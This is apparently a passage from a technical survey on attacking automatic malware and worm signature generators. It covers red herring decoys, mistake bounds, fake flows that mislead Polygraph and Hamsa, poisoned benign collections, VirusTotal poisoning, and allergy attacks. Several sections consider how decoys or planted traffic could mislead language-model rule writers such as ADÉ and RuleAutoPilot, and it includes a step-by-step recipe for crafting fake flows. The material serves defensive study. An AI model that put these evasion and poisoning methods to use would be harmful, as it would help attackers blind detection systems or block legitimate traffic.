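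A learner with unlimited computing time can list every rule that might be correct and predict whatever the majority of them predict. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so a learner that starts with *C* candidates, one of which is correct, makes at most log₂ *C* mistakes.

Such a list is too long when there are many features, and Littlestone proposed a faster algorithm called Winnow. It gives every feature a weight and compares the total weight of the features in a sample with a threshold. After a mistake it changes the weights by multiplication, so the weights of a few relevant features can quickly outgrow those of many irrelevant ones. Winnow learns rules that require any one of a set of features, all of them, or at least a certain number of them.

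Winnow changes weights by multiplication, which greatly reduces its mistakes when most features are decoys. If *k* of *N* features matter, it makes at most on the order of *k* log *N* mistakes. *The Perceptron algorithm versus Winnow* (Kivinen, Warmuth and Auer, 1997) shows that an adversary can force on the order of *kN* mistakes from the Perceptron, an older algorithm that changes weights by addition. A simple learner of conjunctions, which starts with every possible condition and deletes those that prove unnecessary, makes up to *N* + 1 mistakes, according to lecture notes from the University of Oxford. The dropped red herring attack exploits the same weakness, causing one round of misses per decoy. Doubling the number of decoys doubles the number of rounds against such a learner but adds only a fixed amount to Winnow's limit.

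Newsome and colleagues recommended further research on Winnow for this reason, though they did not test it. Winnow's guarantee limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen, so an adversary can time some of them to do the most damage. It also doesn't limit how many copies of a worm get through between corrections.

Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, look instead for a lower limit, the number of mistakes that no learner can avoid. They assume that the correct rule is a conjunction of *n* required features. For each one, the attacker can create a "reflecting set" of *r* features, made up of the required feature and *r* − 1 decoys that the learner considers equally likely to be required. The learner therefore faces r^n possible rules. All labels are correct, and the learner finds out about every mistake and may use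 any kind of rule. The attacker knows the learner's algorithm but not necessarily its settings.

An adversary can force any deterministic learner to make at least *n* log₂ *r* mistakes. The adversary presents a sample that contains half of the remaining candidates for one required feature and every candidate for the others. If the learner calls the sample malicious, the adversary can make it benign by placing the required feature in the missing half. If the learner calls it benign, the adversary can make it malicious by placing the feature in the half that is present. Either way, the learner has made a mistake and half of the candidates remain. The adversary can repeat this log₂ *r* times for each of the *n* features.

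A real attacker cannot decide afterwards which features the attack needs. But if the learner cannot tell the candidates apart, it can only guess on each of these samples and will be wrong half the time. That gives the bound for learners that use randomness, which is half as large.

The bounds are much worse for a learner that must avoid one kind of mistake. Take an attack with three required features and 64 candidates for each, which means 189 decoys in all:

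| Requirement on the learner | Mistakes an attacker can force | With *n* = 3 and *r* = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | *n* log₂ *r* | 18 |
| None, and the learner uses randomness | ½ *n* log₂ *r* on average | 9 |
| No false alarms | *n*(*r* − 1) misses | 189 |
| No misses | r^n − 1 false alarms | 262,143 |

Winnow comes close to the first of these bounds. Venkataraman and colleagues give its limit as *n*(log *r* + log *n*), which is about 23 here, ignoring constant factors.

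A learner that must never cause a false alarm can flag a sample only if it contains every feature the attack might require. The attacker can then remove the decoys one by one, and each removal causes a miss, as in the dropped red herring attack. Security teams usually tolerate very few false alarms, so their learners are close to this case. Requiring a learner never to miss an attack would be far worse, because it would have to flag every combination of features that might be an attack.

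These results are compatible with the success of Bayes rules against decoys because the bounds count mistakes on any sample an adversary might send, including harmless ones built to confuse the learner. A Bayes rule that flags anything containing one rare string would make many such mistakes, but it does well in practice because ordinary traffic rarely contains that string.

Venkataraman and colleagues also consider an easier task, in which the learner has to be right only about attacks and about benign traffic that occurs regularly. If *v* is the largest share of the required features that occur together in normal traffic, and each required feature has *r* candidates, an attacker can force log *r* / log(1/*v*) mistakes from a deterministic learner whose rule adds up weights. For an attack with ten required features, of which at most five occur together in normal traffic, and 64 candidates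 for each feature, that is six mistakes instead of 60. They conclude that learning from patterns may work for attacks that have little in common with normal traffic, if few or no samples are mislabeled.

### Rules from a single sample

When a language model writes a rule from one sample, as ADÉ does from one email, *s* equals 1, and a method that relies on comparing samples cannot identify which strings the attack needs. If the rule required every string in the sample, ten decoys with *p* = 0.5 would make it miss 94% of later copies. The attacker could make the rule miss every later copy by leaving out all the decoys.

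A language model can instead use knowledge from its training. It may flag a second "Host" line in a web request as suspicious, because ordinary requests have only one, but not flag "HTTP/1.1". In malware, it may favour the decryption code over a name the program registers with Windows, because the program can register almost any name but has to decrypt its instructions somehow before it can run them. Alibaba Cloud's model picked out a decryption function in this way. A signature generator would need many samples, or a large benign collection, to reach a comparable result.

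How well this protects against decoys is unknown. Some evidence suggests that models include unnecessary conditions even when nobody is trying to mislead them, such as ADÉ's condition on the recipient's address and LLMCloudHunter's four listed internet addresses. These cases show that the error is possible, but neither involved a planted decoy, so they don't show how often an attacker could cause it.

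An attacker who expects a language model to write the rule would probably choose different decoys from those used against Polygraph. Those only had to recur in the samples and be reasonably rare in benign traffic, but a decoy meant to mislead a model should also look necessary to the attack. A model might ignore two arbitrary bytes in some padding but base a rule on a complicated decryption routine whose output the program never uses, a web address that the malware contacts for no reason, or a distinctive command that has no effect on the rest of the attack. This is inference, as is the guess that such decoys would be harder for a model to rule out in long or obfuscated code, where it is difficult to trace what the program does with each value. A model that could run the sample with parts removed, as well as read it, might be able to tell which features the sample needs.

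Giving the model more samples would not help if the attacker put the same decoys in all of them. If the model gives weight to recurring strings, the extra samples could even make it more confident in the wrong rule.

### Requiring only some of the strings

Rule writers can reduce the damage by not requiring every string. In YARA, the condition `4 of them` flags a file that contains any four of the strings in the rule. Suppose that a rule lists *k* strings and requires at least *m* of them, and that *d* of the *k* strings are decoys. Once the attacker drops the decoys, *k* − *d* strings remain, so the rule still matches only if

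```
k − d ≥ m
```

For example, a model might write a rule that lists eight strings, five of which are decoys. If the attacker leaves the decoys out of the attack, only three strings remain. The rule then misses the attack if it requires four matches, but still flags it if it requires two. A rule that lists *k* strings and requires *m* matches can still flag the attack with up to *k* − *m* decoys, which is four in the first case and six in the second.

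Such a rule also works better against random decoys. If the attacker includes each of the five decoys half the time, a rule that requires all eight strings matches only 1 in 32 new copies. A rule that requires any four matches a copy with the three real features and at least one decoy, so it misses only the 1 in 32 copies that have no decoys.

A low *m* causes more false alarms. Suppose that each of the eight strings occurs in 1% of benign files, independently of the others. About 0.00007% of benign files would then contain at least four of the strings, or fewer than one file in a million, while about 0.27% would contain at least two, or 2,700 files in a million. Requiring two strings instead of four thus causes roughly 4,000 times as many false alarms. Real strings are not independent, because programs that share a library tend to share many strings, and this would raise the false-alarm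 rate of the stricter rule in particular.

The requirement *m* plays the same role as the threshold in a Bayes rule where every string has the same score, so the earlier result about thresholds suggests how to choose it. A model that sees all eight strings in its sample might require six or seven of them, to allow for a little variation, but it would be relying on a count that the attacker inflated. It would be safer to test the rule on a large benign collection and choose the lowest *m* that keeps false alarms within the limit.

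A rule could also give rare strings more weight than common ones, as a Bayes rule does. If three of the eight strings occur in most benign programs, a rule that requires only two matches will flag those programs, however rare the other five strings are.

None of this helps if the model picks mostly decoys. Suppose a sample has 100 candidate strings, of which three are required features and 97 are equally plausible decoys. A model that picks eight at random has only a 1.6% chance of including at least two required features. Even a rule that requires just two of its eight strings to match would nearly always miss the attack once the attacker removed the decoys. An attacker can easily add more decoys, so the model's ability to recognise required features matters more than the choice of *m*.

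### Outside knowledge and the lower bounds

The lower bounds of Venkataraman and colleagues apply to any learner that meets their assumptions, including a language model. But their size depends on *r*, the number of features that the learner cannot distinguish from a required one. For the same sample, *r* can be large for a program that only counts strings and small for a model that can identify what some of those strings do.

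In the earlier example, each of three required features had 64 candidates. If a model could correctly rule out all but four candidates for each, the number of mistakes an attacker could force would fall from 18 to six. For a learner that may not cause false alarms, the number of forced misses would fall from 189 to nine. If the model recognised every required feature, *r* would be 1 and the bound would be zero. The bounds therefore allow for a model that decoys cannot mislead, but it would have to get the missing information from somewhere other than the patterns the attacker controls.

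The attacker controls much of what a model uses. Venkataraman and colleagues say that their results also cover methods that rely on other properties of an attack, if the attacker can manipulate them. The attacker can clearly manipulate function names, comments and the general look of the code, but cannot change how a particular server handles a malformed request. Outside knowledge, such as how a server behaves, therefore seems likely to protect best against exploits of known software and least against malware files, whose writers can change almost everything.

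Wrong outside knowledge can be worse than none, because it can lead a model to dismiss a feature that the correct rule requires. Littlestone's limit of log₂ *C* mistakes holds only if the correct rule is among the *C* candidates, so it no longer applies once the model has ruled that feature out. The model might recover if it reconsidered the feature after enough misses, but simply asking for another draft doesn't ensure that it will.

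The upper limits on mistakes also assume that the learner keeps its past corrections and that the correct rule stays the same. Venkataraman and colleagues point out that without these conditions the learner may never find the correct rule. A language model that drafts each rule from the newest sample alone does not keep its past corrections, unless someone puts the old samples back into the prompt or tests the new rule on them. When malware authors can rewrite the features that a correct rule depends on, even a learner that keeps every correction has to start again.

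## False samples in the malicious and benign collections

Red herring attacks work even when every sample is correctly labelled. An attacker who can also get false samples into the defender's collections doesn't have to rely on decoys in the real attack. False samples in the malicious collection can lead a generator to base its rule on the wrong strings, and samples with attack features in the benign collection can make a correct rule look unusable.

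### Fake flows that travel with the worm

In its designers' tests, Polygraph still produced rules that caught the worm when ordinary web requests made up 80% of the malicious collection. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) showed that a smaller share of false samples can prevent this if the attacker designs them.

In their attack, the worm sends a fake flow along with each copy of itself, to the same machine. The fake doesn't have to exploit anything, so the attacker is free to choose its contents. The worm builds it as follows:

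1. Copy the worm flow and shuffle its bytes, but leave the ordinary parts of the web request, such as "GET" and "HTTP/1.1", in place.
2. Pick a few short strings at random from the worm flow, avoiding the bytes the exploit needs, and write them into the fake.
3. Add fragments of a string that is fairly common in benign traffic. These are for misleading Bayes rules.
4. Scramble any of the exploit's required bytes that have turned up in the fake by chance.

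The fake and its worm then share random strings that no other flow contains, but the fake lacks the required features.

Most initial classifiers of the time would have put both flows in the malicious collection. A honeypot, a machine set up only to attract attacks, flags everything it receives as suspicious. A scan detector flags everything sent by a scanning machine, and the worm and its fake come from the same machine. Shuffling bytes doesn't change how often each value occurs, so a classifier that looks for unusual byte frequencies will probably flag both flows or neither. Some defenders let a worm infect one honeypot and collect only what that machine then sends out. This excludes the incoming fake, but the infected machine now runs the worm and sends out new fakes.

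### One merge step

To cope with stray benign flows, Polygraph repeatedly merges the two groups of samples whose shared rule flags the fewest benign flows. Suppose that the malicious collection contains two worm flows, W1 and W2, and their fakes, F1 and F2. There are six possible first merges:

| Merge | Strings in common | Benign flows that match |
|---|---|---|
| W1 and W2 | Ordinary request parts, the exploit's fixed bytes | A few |
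| W1 and F1 | Ordinary request parts, random strings copied from W1 | Almost certainly none |
| W2 and F2 | Ordinary request parts, random strings copied from W2 | Almost certainly none |
| W1 and F2, W2 and F1, or F1 and F2 | Ordinary request parts | Many |

Perdisci and colleagues used the Apache exploit, whose two distinctive fixed bytes, FF BF, appeared in seven of the 100,459 flows in their benign collection. Each fake shared two random five-byte strings with its worm, and those ten bytes are far less likely to appear in a benign flow than the exploit's two. If every byte matches with the same probability *p*, strings totalling *b* bytes match with probability p^b, so the attacker only has to copy more bytes than the exploit fixes to make the shared strings rarer than the exploit's own.

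Polygraph therefore merges W1 with F1, or W2 with F2. If it starts with W1 and F1, it merges W2 with F2 next, because adding either of them to the first group would leave only ordinary request parts in common. It then stops, because merging the two pairs would also leave only ordinary parts, which cause too many false alarms. Neither group's shared strings include FF BF. Polygraph ignores groups with fewer than three samples, so it would produce no rule in this small example. With more fakes per worm, a group could be large enough to produce a rule, but the rule would require random strings that later copies of the worm don't contain.

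The attack exploits Polygraph's greedy algorithm, which takes the best merge at each step and never reverses one. Searching other groupings might find the correct rule but would take much more computation.

The attack can also fail by chance. Two worm flows often share a short string by coincidence, and the combination of FF BF and that string may not occur in the benign collection. Merging the two worms then looks as good as merging a worm with its fake. Perdisci and colleagues had the program choose at random in such cases.

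### Making benign traffic look worse than the worm

The copied strings don't mislead a Bayes rule, because they differ from pair to pair and each is too rare in the malicious collection to enter the rule. An attacker could send five fakes with each worm. The worm would then make up only a sixth of the collection, below the 20% that Polygraph requires to include a string. Perdisci and colleagues found a way to mislead the rule with only one or two fakes per worm.

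The attacker looks for a string that occurs in about 5–20% of benign flows but not in the worm. In a set of web traffic from 2004, "shockwave-flash" occurred in 11.9% of flows. The attacker cuts the string into overlapping fragments ("shockwave", "hockwave-", "ockwave-f" and so on) and puts most of them in each fake. The fragments are then more common in the malicious collection than in the benign one, so each gets a moderate score. A harmless request that contains the whole string contains every fragment, so it receives the sum of their scores.

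In one published rule, learned from ten worm flows with two fakes each, FF BF scores 8.47 and the ordinary request parts add about 0.5. The rule also lists 11 fragments of "shockwave-flash" that score between 0.8 and 1.7 each, or 15.6 in total. A harmless request that contains "shockwave-flash" therefore scores much higher than the worm, so any threshold low enough to catch the worm also flags the request. With one fake per worm, the highest tested threshold that still caught the worm flagged 11.74% of the benign collection, and any higher threshold missed every copy of the worm.

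Setting the threshold on benign data protected Bayes rules from decoys that never occur in that data, but it doesn't help against strings chosen because they occur there. The total score is misleading because overlapping fragments of one string don't occur independently. Perdisci and colleagues suggest counting each byte of a flow towards only one string. They expect that the attack could still work with several strings cut without overlap, but with fewer false alarms. Filtering out suspicious fragments in advance would be difficult, since they found about 300 usable strings in 5,000 flows and an attacker can cut each one in many ways.

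### Crafted noise against random noise

Polygraph's code was not publicly available, so Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. They put five worm flows in the malicious collection, along with one or two fakes for each, then generated a conjunction rule, a conjunction rule that also requires a fixed order, and a Bayes rule. They counted a conjunction rule as a failure if it didn't match the worm, and a Bayes rule as a failure if it flagged more than 1% of the benign collection.

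They repeated this 45 times with fragments of "Forwarded-For" and "Modified-Since" (set A) and 20 times with fragments of "Cache-Control" and "Range: bytes" (set B):

| Share of runs in which the rule failed | A, one fake | A, two fakes | B, one fake | B, two fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3% | 88.9% | 65% | 95% |
| Ordered conjunction | 60.0% | 73.3% | 40% | 90% |
| Bayes | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
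| All three | 44.4% | 62.2% | 20% | 85% |

With one fake per worm, half of the collection is noise. Perdisci and colleagues conclude that this can prevent useful rules in a majority of cases, but all three rule types failed together in only 44.4% and 20% of runs. A defender who generated all three and could tell which one worked would usually still have had a good rule. With two fakes per worm, or 67% noise, all three types failed in most runs, even though Polygraph had tolerated 80% noise when the noise was random traffic. An attacker could also add decoys to the worm itself. If a run still produced a conjunction rule that matched the worm, the attacker could later evade it by removing the decoys.

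Newsome and colleagues replied that a sound initial classifier such as TaintCheck prevents the attack, because the fakes don't take over a server. Perdisci and colleagues agree that the initial classifier is the underlying weakness. They left programs like TaintCheck out of their study, saying that these have to run on the machines under attack and work poorly against worms that exploit the operating system rather than an application.

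### Fakes against Hamsa

Hamsa doesn't merge samples, so misleading it requires a different kind of fake. In *LISABETH*, Cavallaro, Lanzi and colleagues (2008) put the same decoys into both the worm flows and the fakes. Suppose the malicious collection contains 50 worm flows that have the required features and the decoys, and 60 fakes that have only the decoys. Each decoy then occurs in all 110 flows, and each required feature in 50. Hamsa picks the string that covers the most malicious samples, so it always chooses the decoys if they are rare in benign traffic. The attacker can also set the order in which Hamsa chooses them by sending extra fakes with only the first decoy, only the first two, and so on.

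Hamsa's final step, which adds every string common to the matching samples, doesn't correct the error because those samples include the fakes.

Cavallaro and colleagues tested this with 20 decoys. Hamsa produced a single rule, made entirely of decoys, that missed every new copy of the worm. The system also discarded the worm flows it had already analysed, so running it again could not recover the correct rule from them. The proven limit on how badly Hamsa can perform does not protect against this attack, because the attacker chooses which non-worm flows enter the malicious collection.

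Their own generator, Lisabeth, tries many combinations of strings instead of committing to one. It first tests each string alone, and a string that flags few enough benign flows becomes a rule. Otherwise, Lisabeth combines it with other strings until the combination is specific enough, dropping any combination that covers too few malicious samples. Every working copy of the worm contains all the required features, so some combination of them should remain whatever else the attacker adds. In the tests, Lisabeth produced at least one such rule for each worm, and its rules flagged 0.095% of benign flows on average.

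Cavallaro and colleagues say that Lisabeth resists every attack through the malicious collection as long as the worm has required features. The minimum coverage suggests an exception, because an attacker who sent enough fakes could push the worm's share of the collection below that minimum. Their design includes a filter that accepts only a few flows from each source address, which would make this harder, but they switched it off to test the attack. A worm that has infected many machines can also send fakes from many addresses. Lisabeth issues rules made of decoys along with the correct one, so a defender who deploys them all risks false alarms.

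### Attack features in the benign collection

If an attacker gets the required features into the benign collection, an accurate rule will appear to flag harmless traffic. The generator may then discard the rule or replace it with one that misses the attack.

An attacker can plant a worm's strings in the benign collection by sending harmless web requests that contain them. The stricter the limit on false alarms, the fewer requests the attacker needs. Polygraph's Bayes rule for the Apache worm was not allowed to flag any flow in the benign collection. If one planted request had contained all of the worm's fixed strings, it would have scored as high as the worm. The program would have had to set the threshold above that score, and the rule would have missed every copy whose score came only from those strings. With a limit of 1% and a collection of 100,000 flows, the attacker would need about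 1,000 planted requests.

Polygraph proposes using old traffic, perhaps from a month earlier. The attacker would then have to plant the features a month before releasing the worm. If the vulnerability is already public, server operators can use that month to install a fix. If only the attacker knows about it, the attacker loses little by waiting. Old traffic can also fail to reveal false alarms, because it lacks newer content such as the name of a new browser version. Polygraph also suggests that many sites each collect their own benign traffic, because poisoning all of them would be hard.

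Hamsa is also vulnerable because it applies a limit at every step. An attacker can exclude a required string by making it common in the benign collection, even if the full set of required strings remains rare. Lisabeth applies its limit only to the finished combination. Cavallaro and colleagues argue that this makes Lisabeth more resistant, but they report no experiment on poisoning the benign collection.

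For malware files, the benign collection is usually a set of legitimate programs. An attacker could publish a harmless program containing strings from planned malware and hope that defenders include it. This would be hard if defenders collect only the most popular software. The attacker can instead copy strings and code from popular software into the malware, which creates the same overlap without access to the collection.

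### Public repositories and family labels

Malware researchers often take samples from services that accept files from the public. They also rely on family labels, the names that antivirus vendors give to groups of related malware. Someone who uploads misleading files may therefore influence both the collection and the labels.

The clearest reported case is *VirusTotal Poisoning*, a case study from ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the research organisation MITRE. Investigators at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had submitted many samples of it to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples had the same strings and the same compile time (the recorded time at which a program was built), and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. The investigators concluded that someone had used metame, a tool that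 rewrites a program's machine code, to turn one file into many variants.

The original account says the variants would not always run, while a revised text, *added VirusTotal case-study*, says most won't. Several vendors still labelled them as members of the ransomware family. The revised text adds that the variants poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to recognise the family. Neither version gives error rates from before and after the uploads, so the effect on detection is unknown. The attacker's purpose is also unclear, and PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, a copy of the record, lists the actor as unknown.

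The case shows that broken files can acquire a family label, and that agreement among several vendors doesn't prove that a sample works. It suggests how an attacker could try to steer a detection rule, though it isn't evidence that anyone has. A rule writer that compared these files would find the same strings alongside varying code, and might treat the strings as the reliable part. But all the strings came from one file, so hundreds of variants provide no more evidence about them than the original does. A rule based on those strings would miss the next real version if its strings were different.

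Removing near-duplicates would help, as would running each sample to see whether it does anything harmful. Running samples resembles the use of TaintCheck for worms but is less reliable, because some malware does nothing when it detects a test machine. Matching compile times are a useful clue, but an attacker can change them.

### Finding the attack in sandbox traffic

A current language-model system can face the same sorting problem within a single sample. When malware runs in a sandbox, its traffic is mixed with the machine's routine traffic, such as update checks and time synchronisation. *RuleAutoPilot* recorded or collected such traffic for 1,296 malware samples from 192 families. A flow counted as relevant if it triggered a rule in Emerging Threats Open, a public collection of expert-written Suricata rules. Only 5.3% of the 131,787 flows were relevant, so the noise was well above 80%.

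The system first removes flows that resemble known benign activity. Its designers ran 981 benign programs in a sandbox and recorded recurring features, including domain names, web addresses and the names of servers contacted over encrypted connections. Removing flows matching these features cut 88.8% of the background flows and 2.0% of the relevant ones. About two-thirds of the remaining flows were still background.

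The language model then selects flows and writes rules for them. On average, it selected 79% of the relevant flows, but only 44% of the flows it selected were relevant. Suricata loads each draft and runs it on the malware recording, then on benign recordings. If a draft fails, a program or the model revises it, up to three times.

The designers measured quality by comparing the flows that the new rules flagged with those that the expert rules flagged. They scored the match with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Checking and repairing drafts raised F1 from 0.443 to 0.539, with most of the gain coming from running them on the malware traffic. The benign test hardly changed F1, but it reduced the false-alarm rate from 0.128% to 0.006%. Removing background flows beforehand also had little effect on F1, though it halved the text the model had to process.

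The rules worked reasonably well on other samples from the same family, with an F1 of 0.67 compared with 0.75 for the expert rules. On 200 of the recordings, replacing the open model gpt-oss-120b with Claude Opus 5 raised F1 from 0.524 to 0.656. Every recording had to trigger at least one expert rule, so these comparisons don't show how well the system handles malware that existing rules miss.

None of this noise was adversarial. *RuleAutoPilot* explicitly excludes attackers who study the system and design traffic to evade its rules. Such an attacker could try to make the malware's real communications match the benign features, for example by sending them through a popular online service. If the filter removed those flows, the model would never see them. The malware could also make conspicuous but unnecessary connections. A rule for one of these would pass the test on the malware recording,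 which confirms only that the traffic occurred. It would also pass the benign test if no benign program made a similar connection.

### Other systems that group or filter samples

RuleLLM groups similar code before passing it to the model. Because anyone can upload packages to PyPI, an attacker might upload harmless ones that share some elaborate code with the real malware. If the defenders labeled these packages malicious, the shared code would dominate the group and might end up in the rule. The fakes that misled Polygraph would need a different design to work against RuleLLM, which groups code by similarity and not by false alarms.

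LLMDYara filters strings against benign files, so a string the rule needs may never reach the model if it also occurs in those files. In other systems, benign data affects the rule only after the model has drafted it. GenTI discards rules that cause too many false alarms, so it could discard a correct rule if the benign data contained the attack's features.

ADÉ tests its rules on past mail, and anyone can send mail to its customers. Before a campaign, an attacker could send harmless messages with the same layout, wording and type of attachment as the planned malicious emails. ADÉ's reviewing agents would correctly label these messages harmless, and the system might then narrow its rule until it no longer matched them. The rule would still have to match the original malicious email, but it might depend on a detail that the attacker could change in the next malicious email.

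## Rules that block benign activity

A rule that matches benign activity can cause new harm, unlike one that misses an attack, which leaves the defender about as exposed as before. Security software that applies the rule may delete files that people need or cut off a service they use. An attacker who can get a model to write such a rule can do this damage without breaking into anything.

### Attack-like behaviour with harmless content

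Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, gave the allergy attack its name. It needs no working exploit. An attacker could carry it out as follows:

1. A machine behaves like one that a worm has infected, for example by scanning many addresses, so the initial classifier marks its traffic as suspicious.
2. It sends flows that contain a string from the traffic the attacker wants to block, such as part of a web page's address.
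3. The generator finds the same string in many suspicious flows and writes a rule for it.
4. The filter at the edge of the network drops every request that contains the string.

Autograph, a rule generator from 2004, had a blacklist of harmless content for which it would not write rules. An attacker could still make it block harmless traffic when the blacklist covered part of that traffic.

Chung and Mok trace the problem to generators that extract strings without checking how they relate to the attack. Generators that use a monitor like TaintCheck are less vulnerable, since a string from an ordinary web page plays no part in hijacking a server. But these generators take longer to produce a rule and need a separate monitor for each type of machine.

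### Testing each rule on benign data

The obvious defence is to test each rule on benign traffic before using it, as Polygraph and Hamsa do. A rule that matches today's most popular web page would fail this test immediately. A person could also inspect each rule, but that would lose the speed that made automatic generation useful against worms.

Chung and Mok argue in *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (2007) that harmful rules can still pass a test against a collection of benign traffic, for two reasons. First, the collection contains only past traffic, so the test can't reveal that a rule will match benign traffic that doesn't exist yet. They call an attack that exploits this a type II allergy attack. Second, limiting each rule's false alarms doesn't limit the total, so an attacker can induce many rules that each block a little benign traffic. They call this a type III attack.

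To estimate the damage to a website, they adapted PageRank, the method that Google developed for ranking web pages by the links between them. They imagine a visitor who starts at the home page. At each page, the visitor follows a randomly chosen link with probability *d* = 0.85 and otherwise leaves the site. A page's rank, PR, is the expected number of times the visitor sees it in one visit. If L(*j*) is the number of links on page *j*, the chance that the visitor tries to open a blocked page is

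```
BLP = Σ over blocked pages i  [ d · Σ over pages j that link to i  PR(j) / L(j) ]
```

BLP stands for broken link probability. The ranks in the formula account for blocking, so a blocked page has rank zero and passes no rank to the pages it links to. A visit ends at the first blocked page, so no visit counts twice.

In an invented example, a site's home page links to ten section pages, each of which links to 20 articles of its own. Blocking one section page gives a BLP of 0.85 / 10, or 8.5%. Blocking one article gives 0.085 × 0.85 / 20, or about 0.36%. A rule against a single article would therefore pass a test that allows 1% false alarms, but 200 such rules, one for each article, would affect 72% of visits.

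### Traffic that doesn't exist yet

Many news sites put the date in the address of each new page. A rule for "/02/24/" matches almost nothing until 24 February, when it starts to block that day's news. Chung and Mok recorded the links between pages on CNN.com twice a day for three weeks in early 2007 and calculated the BLP of such rules. Before the date in the rule, the BLP was always below 1.5 in a million, low enough to pass even the strictest limit used in the Polygraph tests. On the date, it was about 6% to 12% by 9 a.m. and as high as 20% by noon.

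These figures assume the benign collection is completely up to date. If it is a week old, the attacker can also use the dates of the past seven days. Seven rules would then take effect at once and affect 25–30% of visits. Polygraph's designers suggested using month-old traffic as a precaution against planted samples, but this would make the date attack stronger.

Collecting traffic over a longer period doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a date occurs in 20% of one day's traffic and in almost none of the previous 30 days' traffic. It then occurs in about 0.65% of the whole collection, which is under a 1% limit.

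Cookies, small pieces of data that a browser sends back to a site with each request, offered similar targets. Amazon's cookies expired after a week and included the day the user's last session started. If the benign collection was more than a week old, seven rules could cover every valid value and block nearly all requests to the site.

### Many small rules

The other attack exploits the variety in normal traffic. Most pages on a large site receive few visits, so a rule against any one of them passes the test. On CNN.com, the 50 most damaging rules of this kind together affected more than 25% of visits, and the top 100 affected about 60%.

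Google gave each user a random identifier in a cookie. A rule for one pair of leading digits would match about 1 in 256 users. Chung and Mok collected ten sets of 100,000 cookies, and each pair occurred in 0.33–0.47% of the cookies. Each of the 256 rules would therefore pass a 1% limit, but together they would block nearly everyone.

| Site | What the rules match | Number of rules | Estimated effect |
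|---|---|---|---|
| CNN.com | Dates in page addresses, with a week-old benign collection | 7 | 25–30% of visits reach a blocked page |
| Amazon.com | Dates in cookies, with a benign collection over a week old | 7 | Nearly all requests blocked |
| CNN.com | Addresses of less popular pages | 100 | About 60% of visits reach a blocked page |
| Google.com | First two digits of a user's identifier | 256 | Nearly all requests blocked |

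Chung and Mok tested the two CNN attacks and the attack on Google's identifiers against a slightly modified copy of Polygraph and their own version of Hamsa. They put three copies of each target string in the malicious collection and used simulated visits as benign traffic. For the attack that targeted dates, the rules' false-alarm rates were within about one percentage point of the estimate. For the one that targeted less popular pages, the rates were up to about six points below it. The rules produced by the Google attack matched every cookie in the test sets.

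The experiments confirm that a benign collection doesn't stop these rules. They don't test whether an attacker could get the strings into the malicious collection, because Chung and Mok put them there directly. Chung and Mok also left out Hamsa's requirement that a string occur in at least 15% of malicious samples. They say that with this requirement, the attacker would need several rounds, each producing six rules.

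Polygraph's Bayes learner took the longest to defeat with many small rules, because it applies its limit to the combined rule. The attack on less popular pages took nearly 100 rounds of rule generation, and the attack on Google took about 130. At one round every ten minutes, an attacker would need about eight hours to use the 50 most damaging strings against CNN.

A stricter limit on how much benign traffic each rule may flag also helps. At a limit of 0.01%, more than 1,000 rules against CNN pages would affect less than 2% of visits. But a strict limit makes the benign collection easier to poison.

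Most web traffic is now encrypted, so a filter at the edge of a network usually can't read these addresses and cookies. But rules for files and emails have similar weaknesses. An attacker could copy new strings from a public test version of a popular program into malware. A rule based on those strings would pass a test on existing software and then flag the new version on the day of its release. Similarly, a rule that matches a company's yearly health insurance notice might match nothing in the past month's mail. No one appears to have tested either attack on a language model that writes rules.

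### Misses or false alarms

Newsome and colleagues devised the correlated outlier attack, which forces a Bayes learner to either miss the worm or block a particular kind of benign traffic. Unlike an allergy attack, it can work even if the malicious collection contains only real attacks.

The attacker picks a type of request that makes up a small but noticeable share of benign traffic and contains several features that are rare elsewhere, then uses those features as decoys. Each copy of the worm includes a random subset of the decoys, whereas the benign requests contain them all. The learner adds up the decoys' scores as if the decoys occurred independently, so the benign requests can score higher than the worm.

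Let α be the number of decoys, β the share of them in each copy of the worm, *q* the share of benign samples that contain a given decoy, and *w* the share that contain the worm's required features. Each decoy then occurs in a share β of the malicious samples and scores log(β/*q*). A harmless request with all the decoys scores α·log(β/*q*), while the worm scores βα·log(β/*q*) + log(1/*w*). Newsome and colleagues' Theorem 5 gives the conditions under which the harmless request scores at least as high:

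```
q < β    and    (β / q)^(βα − α) ≤ w
```

The first condition ensures that the decoys are more common in the malicious collection than in the benign one. Otherwise the learner would not use them.

An attacker who can also inject noise has more room for error. Suppose that a share *N* of the malicious collection is chaff, meaning false samples that contain every decoy and none of the required features. The chaff raises the decoys' scores and lowers those of the required features. Theorem 6 gives the new conditions:

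```
q < N + (1 − N)β    and    (1 − N) · ((N + β(1 − N)) / q)^(βα − α) ≤ w
```

For example, take ten decoys that always occur together in 5% of benign traffic. Each copy of the worm contains three of them, and one benign flow in 100,000 contains all the required features. Using logarithms to base 10, the scores are:

| | No chaff | Half the collection is chaff |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malicious samples with a given decoy | 30% | 65% |
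| Score of one decoy | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Score of the required features | 5.00 | 4.70 |
| **Worm with three decoys** | **7.33** | **8.04** |
| **Harmless request with all ten** | **7.78** | **11.14** |

Without chaff, the left side of the second condition is 6^(−7), or about 0.0000036. This is below *w* = 0.00001, so the attack works. A user who allows 1% false alarms gets a threshold above 7.78, and the rule misses every copy of the worm. A user who allows more than 5% gets a rule that catches the worm but also blocks these requests. Adding more samples of the same worm doesn't change the scores.

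The attacker can't see the defender's benign collection and has to guess *q*. In this example, the attack works if each decoy occurs in at most 5.8% of benign traffic, or at most 13.9% with chaff. The worm itself could then leave out the decoys. An attacker could also plant decoys at a known frequency in the benign collection long before having a vulnerability to exploit, so using old traffic would not prevent this.

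The attack depends on each copy of the worm including only some of the decoys. If every copy had all ten, each decoy would score 1.30, the worm would score 18.0, and the harmless request would score 13.0. A threshold between the two totals would then separate them perfectly.

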